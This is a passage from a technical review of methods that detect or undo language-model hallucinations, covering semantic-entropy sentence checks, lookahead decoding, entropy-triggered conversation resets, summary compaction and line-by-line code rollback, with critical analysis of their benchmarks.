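| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1874 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1890 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. It would be zero if all ten answers gave the same year, and 2.30 if they gave ten different years. With a threshold of 0.5, the claim fails.

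A second model groups two answers together if each implies the other, so "1881" and "It opened in 1881" belong to the same group despite their different wording. "In the 1880s" would form a separate group, because 1881 implies it but it doesn't imply 1881. An answer that is merely vaguer can therefore raise the score.

Entropy also doesn't measure whether the answers agree with the draft. If all ten answers were 1881, the entropy would be zero, and a draft with 1874 would pass a test based only on entropy. To catch this kind of error, a detector must also compare the answers with the draft.

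### Adapting the test to long answers

A sentence from the middle of a biography is hard to test on its own. For example, "He moved there in 1902" doesn't name the person or place, and if a question about it is equally vague, the sampled answers may be about different people. According to Papernotes, the SHARS detector therefore adds the name of the person or thing being discussed to each claim, then writes questions meant to have one clear answer.

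Some questions have several right answers, however precise their wording. If a novelist wrote five books and the detector prompts the model to name one, ten answers might name each book twice. The entropy would be 1.61 nats even though every answer is true. SHARS prompts the model for all valid answers, so that a model that can name all five books gives the same list each time. The detector then averages the entropy over the questions about a claim and rejects the claim if the average exceeds a threshold.

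This takes many model calls. If a drafted sentence had three claims, and the detector asked two questions per claim and sampled five answers per question, it would sample 30 short answers for that sentence, even if SHARS then threw the sentence away. The total grows with the number of claims, questions and answers. A probe could take much less compute. Han, Band and colleagues, in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, found that probes on hidden states performed about as well as compute-heavy sampling methods while using a single sample.

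### When every sentence fails

A model with no information about a subject could draft and discard sentences forever, so SHARS stops after a fixed number of complete rejections in a row. The user gets a refusal if this happens at the start, and otherwise the answer ends with the last accepted sentence. SHARS therefore abstains without a separate test of whether the model has information about the subject.

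The limit also protects accuracy. Repeated sampling gives a false sentence more chances to slip through, and on an obscure subject most drafts are false. Suppose a detector passes 90% of true sentences and 20% of false ones, and the system stops after five rejections in a row:

| | Familiar subject | Obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are true | 80% | 10% |
| Drafts that pass | 76% | 27% |
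| Accepted sentences that are true | 95% | 33% |
| Chance of five rejections in a row | 0.08% | 21% |

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that each draft is independent and either wholly true or wholly false. It illustrates how the same detector can work well on one subject and badly on another. On the obscure subject, the system would write an average of nearly four sentences before stopping, and two thirds of them would be false. A limit of two rejections would raise the chance of stopping at each new sentence to 53% on the obscure subject and 6% on the familiar one, where it would cut many good answers short.

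### More truth or fewer claims

Refusals can raise SHARS's percentages, just as skipping hard cases raised PINOCCHIO's. Suppose a model writes 50 biographies of famous people, in which 80% of the claims are true, and 50 equally long ones of obscure people, in which 20% are true. Overall, 50% of the claims are true. If the model refuses to write about the obscure people, the figure rises to 80%, even though the remaining biographies are no more accurate than before.

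A fair evaluation therefore also has to measure the number of true claims per request, counting a refusal as zero, and the share of requests the system answers. Li, Channing and colleagues report that SHARS substantially reduced hallucinations while keeping answers at least as informative. That would be hard to achieve by deletion alone, so the model probably replaces rejected sentences with other facts it knows.

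Rewriting mixed sentences should also save some true claims, but it can go wrong in more ways than deletion. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared the two on finished answers based on retrieved documents. In one example, a claim combined a supported prison term with an unsupported date. Deletion removed both, while the other methods kept the prison term. In another example, a method that substitutes sentences from the source replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu.

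Three language models were used as judges, and with all three, substitution left more hallucination than deletion, by 1.4 to 7.5 percentage points. Free rewriting also left more than deletion did. Compared with the unrepaired answers, rewriting lowered the share judged hallucinatory by 28 points with Qwen as the judge, 21 with Llama and only 1.5 with Gemma, so an improvement measured by a single automatic judge is weak evidence.

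### Errors that the model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It misses the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, so SHARS accepts these errors and the model builds on them.

Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't solve this. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) resampled confident hallucinations by two models. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral repeated the same wrong token in 68.4% of samples and Qwen in 72.3%, while the right answer appeared in fewer than 7.1%. At 1.0, the wrong token appeared less often, but the text became incoherent and was no more accurate.

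A stricter threshold doesn't solve it either. If seven of ten answers give the same wrong year and the other three each give a different one, the entropy is 0.94 nats. In the bridge example, where six of ten answers were right, it was 0.90. Any threshold low enough to catch the wrong year by a clear margin also rejects the bridge fact, which the model gets right more often than not. If nine of ten answers agree on the wrong year, the entropy falls to 0.33, so the error looks safer than the correct answer in the bridge example.

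The test may also get weaker after it misses a first error. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims by four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another than on the first in a run. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.26 nats on the first claim and 0.17 on those that followed. Both are below the 0.33 nats of a nine-to-one split between two meanings, so even the first unsupported claim often showed little measured uncertainty.

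This supports testing each sentence before the model writes the next, while the signal is strongest. The decline may also affect SHARS less if its questions omit the earlier text, since models often reject their own false claims in a new conversation.

### Long answers, but no long source

The tests of SHARS use long answers that the model writes from memory, such as the biographies in FActScore. This benchmark breaks each biography into small claims and measures how many a reference source supports. The tests do not use long source documents, so they provide little evidence about contextual hallucination.

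If a supplied report gives the wrong opening year for a bridge and the model's summary gives the right one from memory, all ten answers may agree with the summary. SHARS will then keep a claim that the report contradicts.

A developer could put the report in the prompt for every question. Semantic entropy would then measure how consistently the model reads the report, which is closer to what matters for a summary, but the model might misread it the same way each time. This would also take much more compute, because even with the report in the KV cache, every token of those 30 short answers would attend to the whole report unless the system narrowed the window. Li, Channing and colleagues describe SHARS as compatible with outside evidence but leave this to future work.

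### HALLUCANA: looking ahead before choosing a word

SHARS detects a bad sentence only after generating all of it. *HalluCana* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, developed at Amazon, that tries to avoid generating such sentences. The method uses two small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states, and it can act at two points.

Before the model writes anything, one HALLUCANA classifier uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the answer will be factual. If the score is too low, HALLUCANA refuses to answer. SHARS refuses only after a series of failed sentences.

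If writing goes ahead, HALLUCANA looks for tokens with high entropy. In "King Charles was born in the Buckingham Palace", the choice of "Buckingham" matters, but "Palace" follows almost automatically. At each uncertain point the system takes these steps:

1. It takes the three most probable next tokens.
2. The model continues each one greedily until it has up to eight tokens, or until the sentence ends.
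3. The other classifier scores the hidden state at the end of each continuation.
4. HALLUCANA vetoes options whose score is too low. For the rest, it multiplies the model's own score by a power of the classifier's score and picks the highest.

If it rejects all three, it writes a full stop. That prevents the false statement but may leave a fragment such as "She was born in." Rolling back to the start of the sentence would also remove the fragment.

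HALLUCANA uses high entropy only to choose which words to check. Li, Dayanik and colleagues point out that a model may be uncertain simply because it could turn to several topics, so they leave the judgment to the classifier. But the system never checks a false word that the model writes with low entropy, though the check before writing may catch some of these cases by refusing the whole request.

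On 500 biographies, HALLUCANA improved the quality of the answers by up to 2.5 times and used less than a sixth of the computation of competing methods. The models, Falcon 7B and Flan-UL2, are old by now. The measure of quality also matters here, because it combines truth, length and refusals:

quality = Σ (share of claims supported − γ) · (number of claims) / (number of requests · √response rate)

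An answer scores above zero only if the fraction of its claims that are supported exceeds the constant γ. With γ at 0.5, an answer with 20 claims scores 4 if 70% are supported and −2 if 40% are. An answer with five claims, all supported, scores 2.5. A short, correct answer can therefore score lower than a longer one with several mistakes.

A refusal adds nothing to the sum but lowers the response rate, which raises the result. Suppose a system answers 25 of 100 requests and scores 4 on each answer. Its average is 1 over all requests and 4 over the answered ones, and the formula gives the geometric mean of these two averages, which is 2. A system that answered all 100 requests and scored 1 on each would have the same sum but a result of only 1. Part of a 2.5-fold improvement could therefore come from refusing.

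### DESCAPE: steering the choice of candidates

DESCAPE also acts before the model selects a word, but it doesn't generate text ahead. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for layers that models use to recall facts. They switched off part of seven neighboring layers at a time, leaving attention untouched, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. It fell most for layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and for layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B.

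They then used these layers to compute a signal for each candidate token v:

δ(v) = log p(v) − log p(v with those layers switched off)

The signal was close to zero for function words and higher for names and numbers. Invented tokens had extreme values more often than sound ones. DESCAPE therefore treats a moderate signal as a sign of recall and a very high one as a warning:

score(v) = log p(v) − 0.5 · max(0, δ(v) − 3) + (0.3 if 0.5 ≤ δ(v) < 3)

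In one of the paper's examples, the question is which Northern European country has had the best PISA school test results since 2015. Llama preferred "Finland", but the expected answer was Estonia. Suppose "Finland" has a probability of 0.6 and a signal of 5, and "Estonia" has a probability of 0.2 and a signal of 2. Their scores are −1.51 and −1.31, so "Estonia" ranks higher. If their probabilities were 0.97 and 0.01, "Finland" would still score much higher, so this correction also depends on the model assigning the right answer a reasonable probability.

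DESCAPE uses a small probe to predict the signal, because switching layers off at every step would require running the model twice. Like beam search, it keeps the five best partial answers at each step. It took 1.10 times as long per token as greedy decoding. Most of that efficiency comes from a rule that ends the search early. In a smaller test, the time per token roughly doubled without this rule.

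The FActScore results, as the percentage of claims supported, depend heavily on the model:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | DESCAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.7 | 41.4 | 40.8 |

Even Llama's 20-point gain may come less from the signal than it seems. On a pilot set of 100 requests, Llama scored 61.6 with the full method and 57.8 with both the penalty and the bonus set to zero, so the signal added less than four points there. The pilot requests may have been easier, or other parts of the search may have produced much of the gain. FActScore also measures only the share of claims that are supported, so the figures don't show whether DESCAPE's biographies contained fewer claims.

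Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that DESCAPE doesn't distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that knows it but picks the wrong word. DESCAPE mainly addresses the second problem. When the model lacks the fact, a refusal is more useful than a different guess.

Chakrabarti tested a stronger form of steering that uses a larger model as a reference. Where the two models diverge too far, the method gives less weight to tokens on which their disagreement is unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement the same. With the best setting for each model, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. The answers' length changed by no more than 0.5% and their number of claims by no more than 10%, so the reduction did not come from saying less. The method makes less sense as a practical tool, because anyone who can run the larger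 model at every step could use it to write the answer.

### Judging a sentence by what might come next

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* also uses possible continuations, but it uses them to judge a sentence that has already been written. If false sentences tend to lead to more false sentences, the continuations may reveal whether the original sentence is false. The method samples several next sentences, adds each to the prompt in turn, and has a detector judge the original sentence each time. The score is the average of these judgments.

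It needs only the text, so it works on answers from closed models. The researchers added sampled continuations to three existing checks and measured the average AUC over six datasets:

| Detector model | Asking directly | Comparing with other full answers | Comparing with a rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.689 → 0.711 | 0.735 → 0.748 | 0.657 → 0.708 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.599 → 0.632 | 0.694 → 0.724 | 0.654 → 0.677 |
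| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.674 → 0.694 | 0.667 → 0.673 | 0.549 → 0.608 |

The improvements are consistent but small. For the direct question, some of the gain may come from averaging four yes-or-no answers instead of using one. A single answer gives a very coarse score, and the average is finer and less noisy whatever the continuations contain. The comparison with other full answers already averaged four judgments, so its gain of 0.006 to 0.030 is a fairer test of the continuations.

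Looking several sentences ahead usually helped more than sampling more versions of the next sentence. The quality of the continuations also mattered. Qwen often produced the same empty phrase, such as "Sure!", which provides no evidence.

The method scored existing text and triggered no retries. In a system like SHARS, sampling four continuations of every draft would add to an already large amount of computation, but if the draft passed, the system could keep one of the continuations as the next draft.

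## Restarting a conversation from a rewritten prompt: ERGO

SHARS and the systems before it roll back within a single answer. ERGO (Entropy-guided Resetting for Generation Optimization), which Khalid and colleagues introduced in October 2025, instead restarts the whole conversation from a rewritten prompt when the model's uncertainty jumps.

### Tasks revealed one piece at a time

ERGO addresses a weakness that Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured in 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including maths, code and database queries, and split each into small pieces called shards. A simulated user revealed at most one shard per message, and the model replied each time. On most tasks, the model counted as successful if it gave the right answer at any point in the conversation.

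Scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the shards as a list in one message, so splitting the text was not the main cause of the drop. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same question more than doubled. Models tended to answer before they had all the information, then relied too heavily on those early answers. This resembles snowballing, although here an early answer may be a reasonable guess that later information overturns.

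### A jump in entropy as the trigger

ERGO compares the average token entropy of each reply with that of the previous one:

ΔH̄ₜ = H̄ₜ − H̄ₜ₋₁

If the change exceeds a threshold τ, ERGO resets the conversation. The table shows how this might work on one of Laban and Hayashi's maths problems, with invented entropies and a threshold of 0.2.

| Turn | What the user reveals | Average entropy | Change |
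|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight? | 0.31 | – |
| 2 | His opponent is his sister | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | 0.33 | +0.04 |
| 4 | He needs 60 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 0.52 | +0.22 |

After turn 4 the model answers "three hours", which is correct given the information so far. At turn 5 it tries to patch that answer by adding the 72 minutes needed to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in three hours, but it leaves out the snowballs that melt during those 72 minutes. The change of 0.22 exceeds the threshold, so ERGO has the model rewrite the user's five messages as a single clear prompt. A new instance then reads only that prompt: "Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long until he has 60?" It calculates a net gain of 12 an hour and answers five hours. The conversation continues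 from the new prompt and answer.

The trigger measures change in entropy, so it can miss a gradual rise. If average entropy went from 0.30 to 0.45, 0.60 and then 0.75, it would more than double without any single increase above 0.2. Like other uncertainty triggers, it also misses confident errors.

Khalid and colleagues set a separate threshold for each model, using about 80 examples from maths conversations. GPT-4.1 solves about 90% of such problems when given them whole, so they used the 90th percentile of its entropy changes, which was 0.2. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o were 0.03 and 0.3. It isn't obvious why a model's accuracy should determine how many of its turns count as suspicious, but the choice worked reasonably well for Llama. A threshold of zero caused more resets and did no better, while 0.08 caused fewer resets and did worse.

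OpenAI's models exposed probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so their entropy values are approximate. The approximation matters most for short replies, which have few tokens to average. Using the same approximation to set the threshold probably removes some of the bias.

### Gains for all five models

Khalid and colleagues tested ERGO on five of the six tasks: code, database queries, function calls, maths, and writing a caption for a table of data. The scores below are averages of their results on these five tasks. The last column is estimated from their figures for how often each model reset and how long a typical conversation was, about six shards.

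| Model | Without resets | With ERGO | Resets per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 50.9 | 120 |
| Phi-4 | 36.4 | 59.2 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 | 71.8 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 74.1 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 77.0 | 16 |

The average relative gain was 56.6%. Peak performance, the 90th percentile of repeated runs on a question, rose by 24.7%. Variability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, fell by 35.3%.

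Scores rose in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on captions, where the score fell from 13.3 to 12.3. Khalid and colleagues explain that this model struggled to rewrite prompts containing whole tables, so a reset could damage the data the model had to describe.

Each reset takes two extra model calls, one to rewrite the prompt and one to answer it. With one shard per turn, resets increase the number of calls by about 40% for Llama and 4% for GPT-4o.

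### Too few resets to explain the gains

With 12 resets per 100 questions, ERGO could turn at most 12 of GPT-4o's failures into successes, yet the model's average score rose by 23 points. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 also gained more than their resets could account for. These reset estimates could be too low if the published reset frequency is an average of separate figures for each task, since one task with very few resets would distort it. Otherwise, a large part of the three models' improvement must have another cause.

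The baseline is a likely candidate. Khalid and colleagues copied the scores for conversations without resets from Laban and Hayashi instead of rerunning those conversations. Any difference between the two studies in the sample of questions, the simulated user or the scoring software would then look like an effect of ERGO.

The fall in variability has a similar problem. Laban and Hayashi ran each question ten times, and Khalid and colleagues ran it three times. Fewer runs make the measured gap smaller even if the model behaves identically. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the usual percentile formula gives an average gap of about 98 points with ten runs and 60 with three. That difference is as large as the reported improvement. Fewer runs also lower measured peak performance, so they can't explain why it rose.

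The comparison with other reset schedules is more reliable because those runs used the same setup. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50 questions per task, and the system reset the conversation either on an entropy jump, at random, or after every five shards. Entropy-based resets scored highest on all three tasks. On database queries they gained 40.0 points over the copied baseline, compared with 26.1 for the fixed schedule, but they used 96 resets against 44, so some of the advantage may come from resetting more often. Function calls provide better evidence that the timing helps, because ERGO gained 12.5 points with 41 resets, while the fixed schedule gained 8.5 and the random one 4.5, both with more resets. However, ERGO's four-point lead over the fixed schedule is only two questions in 50.

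### A simpler method did as well or better

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), which proposes a different reset system, includes an outside test of ERGO with GPT-5-mini. Its researchers replayed saved conversations and had the model regenerate only the last reply. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| What the model read before its last reply | Maths | Code | Database | Function calls |
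|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
| Context produced by ERGO | 80.0 | 43.9 | 12.0 | 43.5–52.2 |
| The user's messages joined into one | 80.0 | 68.4 | 32.0 | 87.0 |
| The conversation without the model's replies | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |

ERGO beat the full conversation on every task, so its benefit is not confined to its developers' own setup. But joining the user's messages, without measuring entropy or rewriting anything, did as well on maths and much better on the other tasks. Each task had only 19 to 25 questions, and the researchers chose questions that GPT-5-mini often failed, which makes almost any second attempt look good. This selection affects every method in the table, so it doesn't explain why ERGO did worse than the simpler ones.

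Joining works well here partly because the benchmark guarantees that the user's messages contain the whole task. Removing the model's replies also seems to matter. When Laban and Hayashi had the user repeat all earlier shards in every message but left the replies in place, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 65.3. Repeating the shards just once, at the end, raised it to 76.6, well below the 90.9 it reached when given one complete list. Repetition can also harm document search. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the keyword method BM25 did worse with restated messages than without them.

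### Why the model's own replies do damage

The outside test also supports ERGO's choice to show the rewriter only the user's messages. In the rival system, one step extracts the user's requirements and a second step then checks the model's work. When the first step could also read the model's replies, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on maths and from 53% to 11% on code. Telling the model to ignore the replies did not close the gap.

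*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) found the same weakness in instructions to forget. A user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim. Across 14 combinations of model and question set, verbal repairs such as a retraction or an instruction to disregard the earlier messages restored normal behavior in only two or three. Deleting the history restored it in all 14, as expected, since little but the original question remains. A neutral summary restored it in 11. All seven models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

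*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that more of the problem comes from models misreading vague requests, and uses a mediator to turn each request into explicit instructions. If so, ERGO's rewriting may help by making the request clearer as well as by removing old replies. But in *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the replies explain at least part of the problem. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to respond more as it would if its earlier replies were absent, and to answer the final message as if it had the complete task. The model's score on gradually revealed tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.1 without any resets.

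### From task success to hallucination

Khalid and colleagues measured whether the model completed the task, not whether it invented anything. A model can write failing code or get a sum wrong without hallucinating. They also left out Laban and Hayashi's only long-context task, summarizing about twenty documents with citations, which would have come closest to testing for contextual hallucination. ERGO's prompts were short, averaging roughly 260 to 310 tokens.

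*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from real conversations that old replies spread false facts. The researchers had GPT-5.2 continue 150 user chats and used another model to look for errors carried over from earlier replies. The second model flagged 104 of 729 turns, including 27 in which GPT-5.2 had repeated a false fact. When the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, all the repeated false facts disappeared. This shows that length alone did not cause the repetition, but the result is to be expected because the replacement text did not contain the false facts.

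Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, gives a first-hand account of a similar failure in a continuously running personal assistant. The software had saved an automatic system alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later the user asked an unrelated question, and the assistant replied with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. Wu fixed this by removing alerts from the history before the model reads it, which deletes much less than a reset.

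### What a new prompt can lose

ERGO discards everything the model wrote, including the parts that were right. This is harmless when the user's messages describe the whole task, but it is a serious problem when the user says "shorten the second paragraph" and the paragraph exists only in a deleted reply. In the chats that Huang and colleagues studied, only 36.4% of user messages made sense on their own, although many others needed just the previous exchange. Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full history. ERGO could probably use such summaries with little overhead.

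Models can fail completely at tool use when their own earlier messages are removed. In a telephone-support test from *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, three models completed 68% to 79% of tasks with the full history and none without those messages. The messages held the results of diagnostic checks, so without them the models repeated the checks until they ran out of steps. Khalid and colleagues did not test ERGO on tasks of this kind, but its rewriter would not see such results either.

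Agents that work for hours already restart from summaries, but they do so to stay within the context window. When the text nears the window's limit, the model summarizes the work so far and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), by the developers of one such system, reports that compaction raised the share of long programming tasks solved by 12.3 points with no increase in total tokens. Without compaction, a session that outgrows its window fails, so this gain doesn't show that removing old text corrected any errors.

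*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what such summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summarizing prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

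Task scores barely reflected this loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, partly because they could reread their files. But instructions on how to work often appear only in the conversation. In 44 real programming sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the features users requested, but about 36% of their instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. ERGO's tests also measured only task success, so they could miss the same kind of loss.

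Losses can also build up when each summary is written from the previous one. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports accuracy of only 32% to 52% on memory tests in five conversations after three rounds of compaction. Repeated rewriting is also a practical concern with ERGO, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged more than one reset per question. A system could limit these losses by storing the user's original messages, writing every new prompt from them, and copying explicit rules word for word.

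## Which part of rollback does the work: a controlled test on program code

A rollback system combines a check, a return to earlier text and a changed retry, so a better score alone doesn't show which part helped. The parts are easier to separate with program code, because running a program shows whether it works. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues tested rollback this way on seven code models, six with about 7 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Five of their benchmarks measure whether programs work, and a sixth scores security fixes.

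### Writing and checking one line at a time

The method builds on a system that Jiang, Dong and colleagues introduced in *ROCODE* (2024). It repeats these steps:

1. The model writes one line.
2. The system patches the unfinished program so that it can run, for example by adding a temporary exit to an open loop. It then checks the syntax, runs the problem's public tests and looks for repeated code.
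3. If the line passes, the system keeps it.
4. If the line fails, the system returns to the place named in the error report.
5. If the report names no usable place, or the same place has already failed twice in a row, the system returns to the start of the statement with the highest uncertainty score.
6. It multiplies the weight of the failed branch by 0.9, and the model writes again.

The system rolls back when the code fails a check. It uses the error report to choose where to roll back to, or the uncertainty score if the report doesn't help. Unlike FLARE's probability threshold, a failed test can expose an error even when the model was confident. Separate hidden tests score only the finished program.

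### Rollback against starting over

In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues gave rollback and restarts the same budget of 1,536 tokens per problem. Rollback solved more problems with every model on all five functional benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, it raised the 34-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 48% to 61%. But these runs used greedy decoding, under which a restart from the same prompt should produce the same program. CodeLlama-7B scored exactly the same with restarts as with a single attempt, so we can learn little from this comparison about the value of a second try.

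A separate test with CodeLlama-7B used a temperature of 0.2, which lets restarts vary. CodeForces2305 is a set of 90 competition problems.

| Strategy | HumanEval: solved | Average tokens | Average rollbacks | CodeForces2305: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from the original prompt | 23.17% | 1,224 | – | 2.22% |
| Return to the reported error line | 32.32% | 935 | 72 | 2.22% |
| Full method | 41.46% | 644 | 13 | 4.44% |

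The full method solved 68 HumanEval problems, compared with 53 for error-line rollback and 38 for restarts. It also generated the fewest tokens, so extra computation can't explain its lead. On the competition problems, the difference was only two problems, with four solved versus two.

Error-line rollback generated about 13 tokens per rollback, so it probably used much of its budget rewriting the same line. The full method could escape this repetition by returning to an uncertain statement.

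The restart baseline was still weak, because most restarts probably resembled the first attempt. At a temperature of 0.2, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes 88–12. Jiang, Dong and colleagues tested a stronger version, also with CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval, in which restarts kept the penalties on failed branches. It solved 50.6% of the problems, almost as many as returning to the error line (51.2%), while their full method solved 57.3%. So some of the benefit that Wu and colleagues attribute to rollback may come from steering the model away from earlier failures.

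Rollback also did well against restarts that included error messages. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) had the newer model Qwen3-4B translate programs between languages. Their system, DTV, checks the code as the model writes it and adds any error message to the prompt before a retry. With equal token limits, DTV raised the share of C-to-Rust translations that compiled from 72.3% to 82.0%, and the share of JavaScript-to-TypeScript translations that passed the checks from 33.3% to 46.0%. However, when Gemma 4 wrote the code, restarts overtook DTV on the Rust task at higher token limits.

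### What each part adds

Wu and colleagues also switched parts of their method on and off, using CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval:

| Version | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 0.23 |
| Checks without rollback | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty-guided rollback without error reports | 0.27 |
| Rollback guided by error reports | 0.33 |
| Full method without the branch penalty | 0.37 |
| Full method | 0.39 |

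Checking alone adds only two points, because the model can't remove the errors it finds. Going back to the reported error and trying again raises the score from 0.25 to 0.33. Changing where the model returns to raises it further, to 0.39, and this gain can be attributed to the return point because both versions use the same checks, budget and penalty. The penalty accounts for about two points.

The 0.27 result is harder to interpret because the paper does not specify what triggers a rollback in that version. Relying on uncertainty may have caused rollbacks at the wrong moments, to the wrong places, or both.

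The test covers one older model on one benchmark, with a single run of each version. The six-point gain from uncertainty amounts to about ten problems. The separate test at temperature 0.2 also favored uncertainty, by 15 problems, but it used the same model and problems.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues' ablation more clearly separates deciding whether to roll back from choosing where to return. When their system used only entropy to choose the return point, the pass rate fell from 57.3% to 49.4%. When entropy instead replaced the compiler and tests as the error detector, the pass rate fell to 45.1%, and only 76.2% of programs compiled, compared with 97.6% for the full method and 75.1% for plain sampling. Entropy was therefore a poor substitute for the compiler and tests, although it helped as a supplement to their error reports.

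The absolute scores in the two studies are not comparable. With greedy decoding, CodeLlama-7B solved 31.1% of HumanEval in the earlier study and 23% in the later one, and neither paper explains the difference.

### Does entropy find the mistake?

In a diagnostic run on HumanEval, entropy determined the return point for 1,346 of 1,889 rollbacks, although it was meant as a fallback. This is probably because 58% of the rollbacks followed a failed test assertion, which shows that the result is wrong but often doesn't show which line caused the error.

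Wu and colleagues report that 86% of the entropy-chosen points were within three lines of the reported error. But only 226 of the 1,346 rollbacks had an error line to compare with, and three lines can cover much of a short function. The program passed its next check after 78% of the entropy-chosen rollbacks, but they did not compare these points with randomly chosen ones.

The line the compiler reports may also be the wrong one to rewrite. In Rust, a variable cannot change unless its declaration marks it as mutable. If the model leaves this out, the compiler may report an error several lines later, where the program changes the variable, and rewriting that line doesn't fix the declaration.

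Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues examined 45 translations in which the eventual fix changed a line before the reported error. The statement with the highest entropy contained the changed line in only two cases. In 28 cases it started after that line, so rolling back to that statement would have left the mistake in place. The sample included only errors with an earlier cause, so the failure rate across all errors may be lower.

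Entropy can also send the system too far back. *SemGuard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the mistake was on line 10, but ROCODE returned to line 3 and deleted correct code in between.

DTV, which does not use entropy, first rewrites the failed statement. If the same error recurs, it returns to the start of the enclosing block or function. In a test on 100 Rust translations, removing this wider rollback lowered the pass rate from 85% to 79%. However, in one case the wider rollback deleted an entire useful beginning that the model then failed to replace.

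The same test suggests that the information available on the retry matters even more. Without compiler messages in the prompt, the pass rate fell to 74%. In a replay of 81 failures from identical starting points, the next check passed in 36 cases when the prompt included the compiler's message, and in 22 when the system only penalized the failed branch.

### Entropy led on average, but not everywhere

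Wu and colleagues compared eight uncertainty signals without changing the rest of the method. Besides entropy, they tested the average negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the chosen tokens were:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n tokens in a statement. Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p(v)², is another measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, not logits, and the score is one minus the margin.

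The first three columns below show the published pass rates, in percent, averaged over all seven models. The last column is for CodeLlama-7B, the model in the ablation.

| Signal | HumanEval | MBPP (short Python tasks) | HumanEval in C++ | CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 46.9 | 31.1 | 38.1 | 39 |
| Average negative log-likelihood | 46.0 | 30.3 | 35.0 | 42 |
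| Average margin | 45.6 | 30.1 | 35.9 | 44 |
| Average Gini impurity | 45.4 | 30.0 | 35.7 | 39 |
| One minus top probability, highest in statement | 44.0 | 29.4 | 34.6 | 43 |
| One minus top probability, averaged | 43.6 | 28.6 | 34.4 | 40 |
| Predictive entropy, five passes | 43.6 | 28.7 | 33.0 | 36 |
| Variation ratio, five passes | 42.0 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 37 |

Entropy had the highest average on all three benchmarks, and negative log-likelihood came second on two of them. No signal was best for every model. For CodeLlama-7B, entropy tied for fifth place, and the best and worst signals differed by eight points, more than the six points that uncertainty added in the ablation. All eight signals beat the 33% that this model reached without uncertainty, so having an alternative return point may matter more than which signal is used to choose it. Rolling back to a randomly chosen statement would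 have been a useful comparison.

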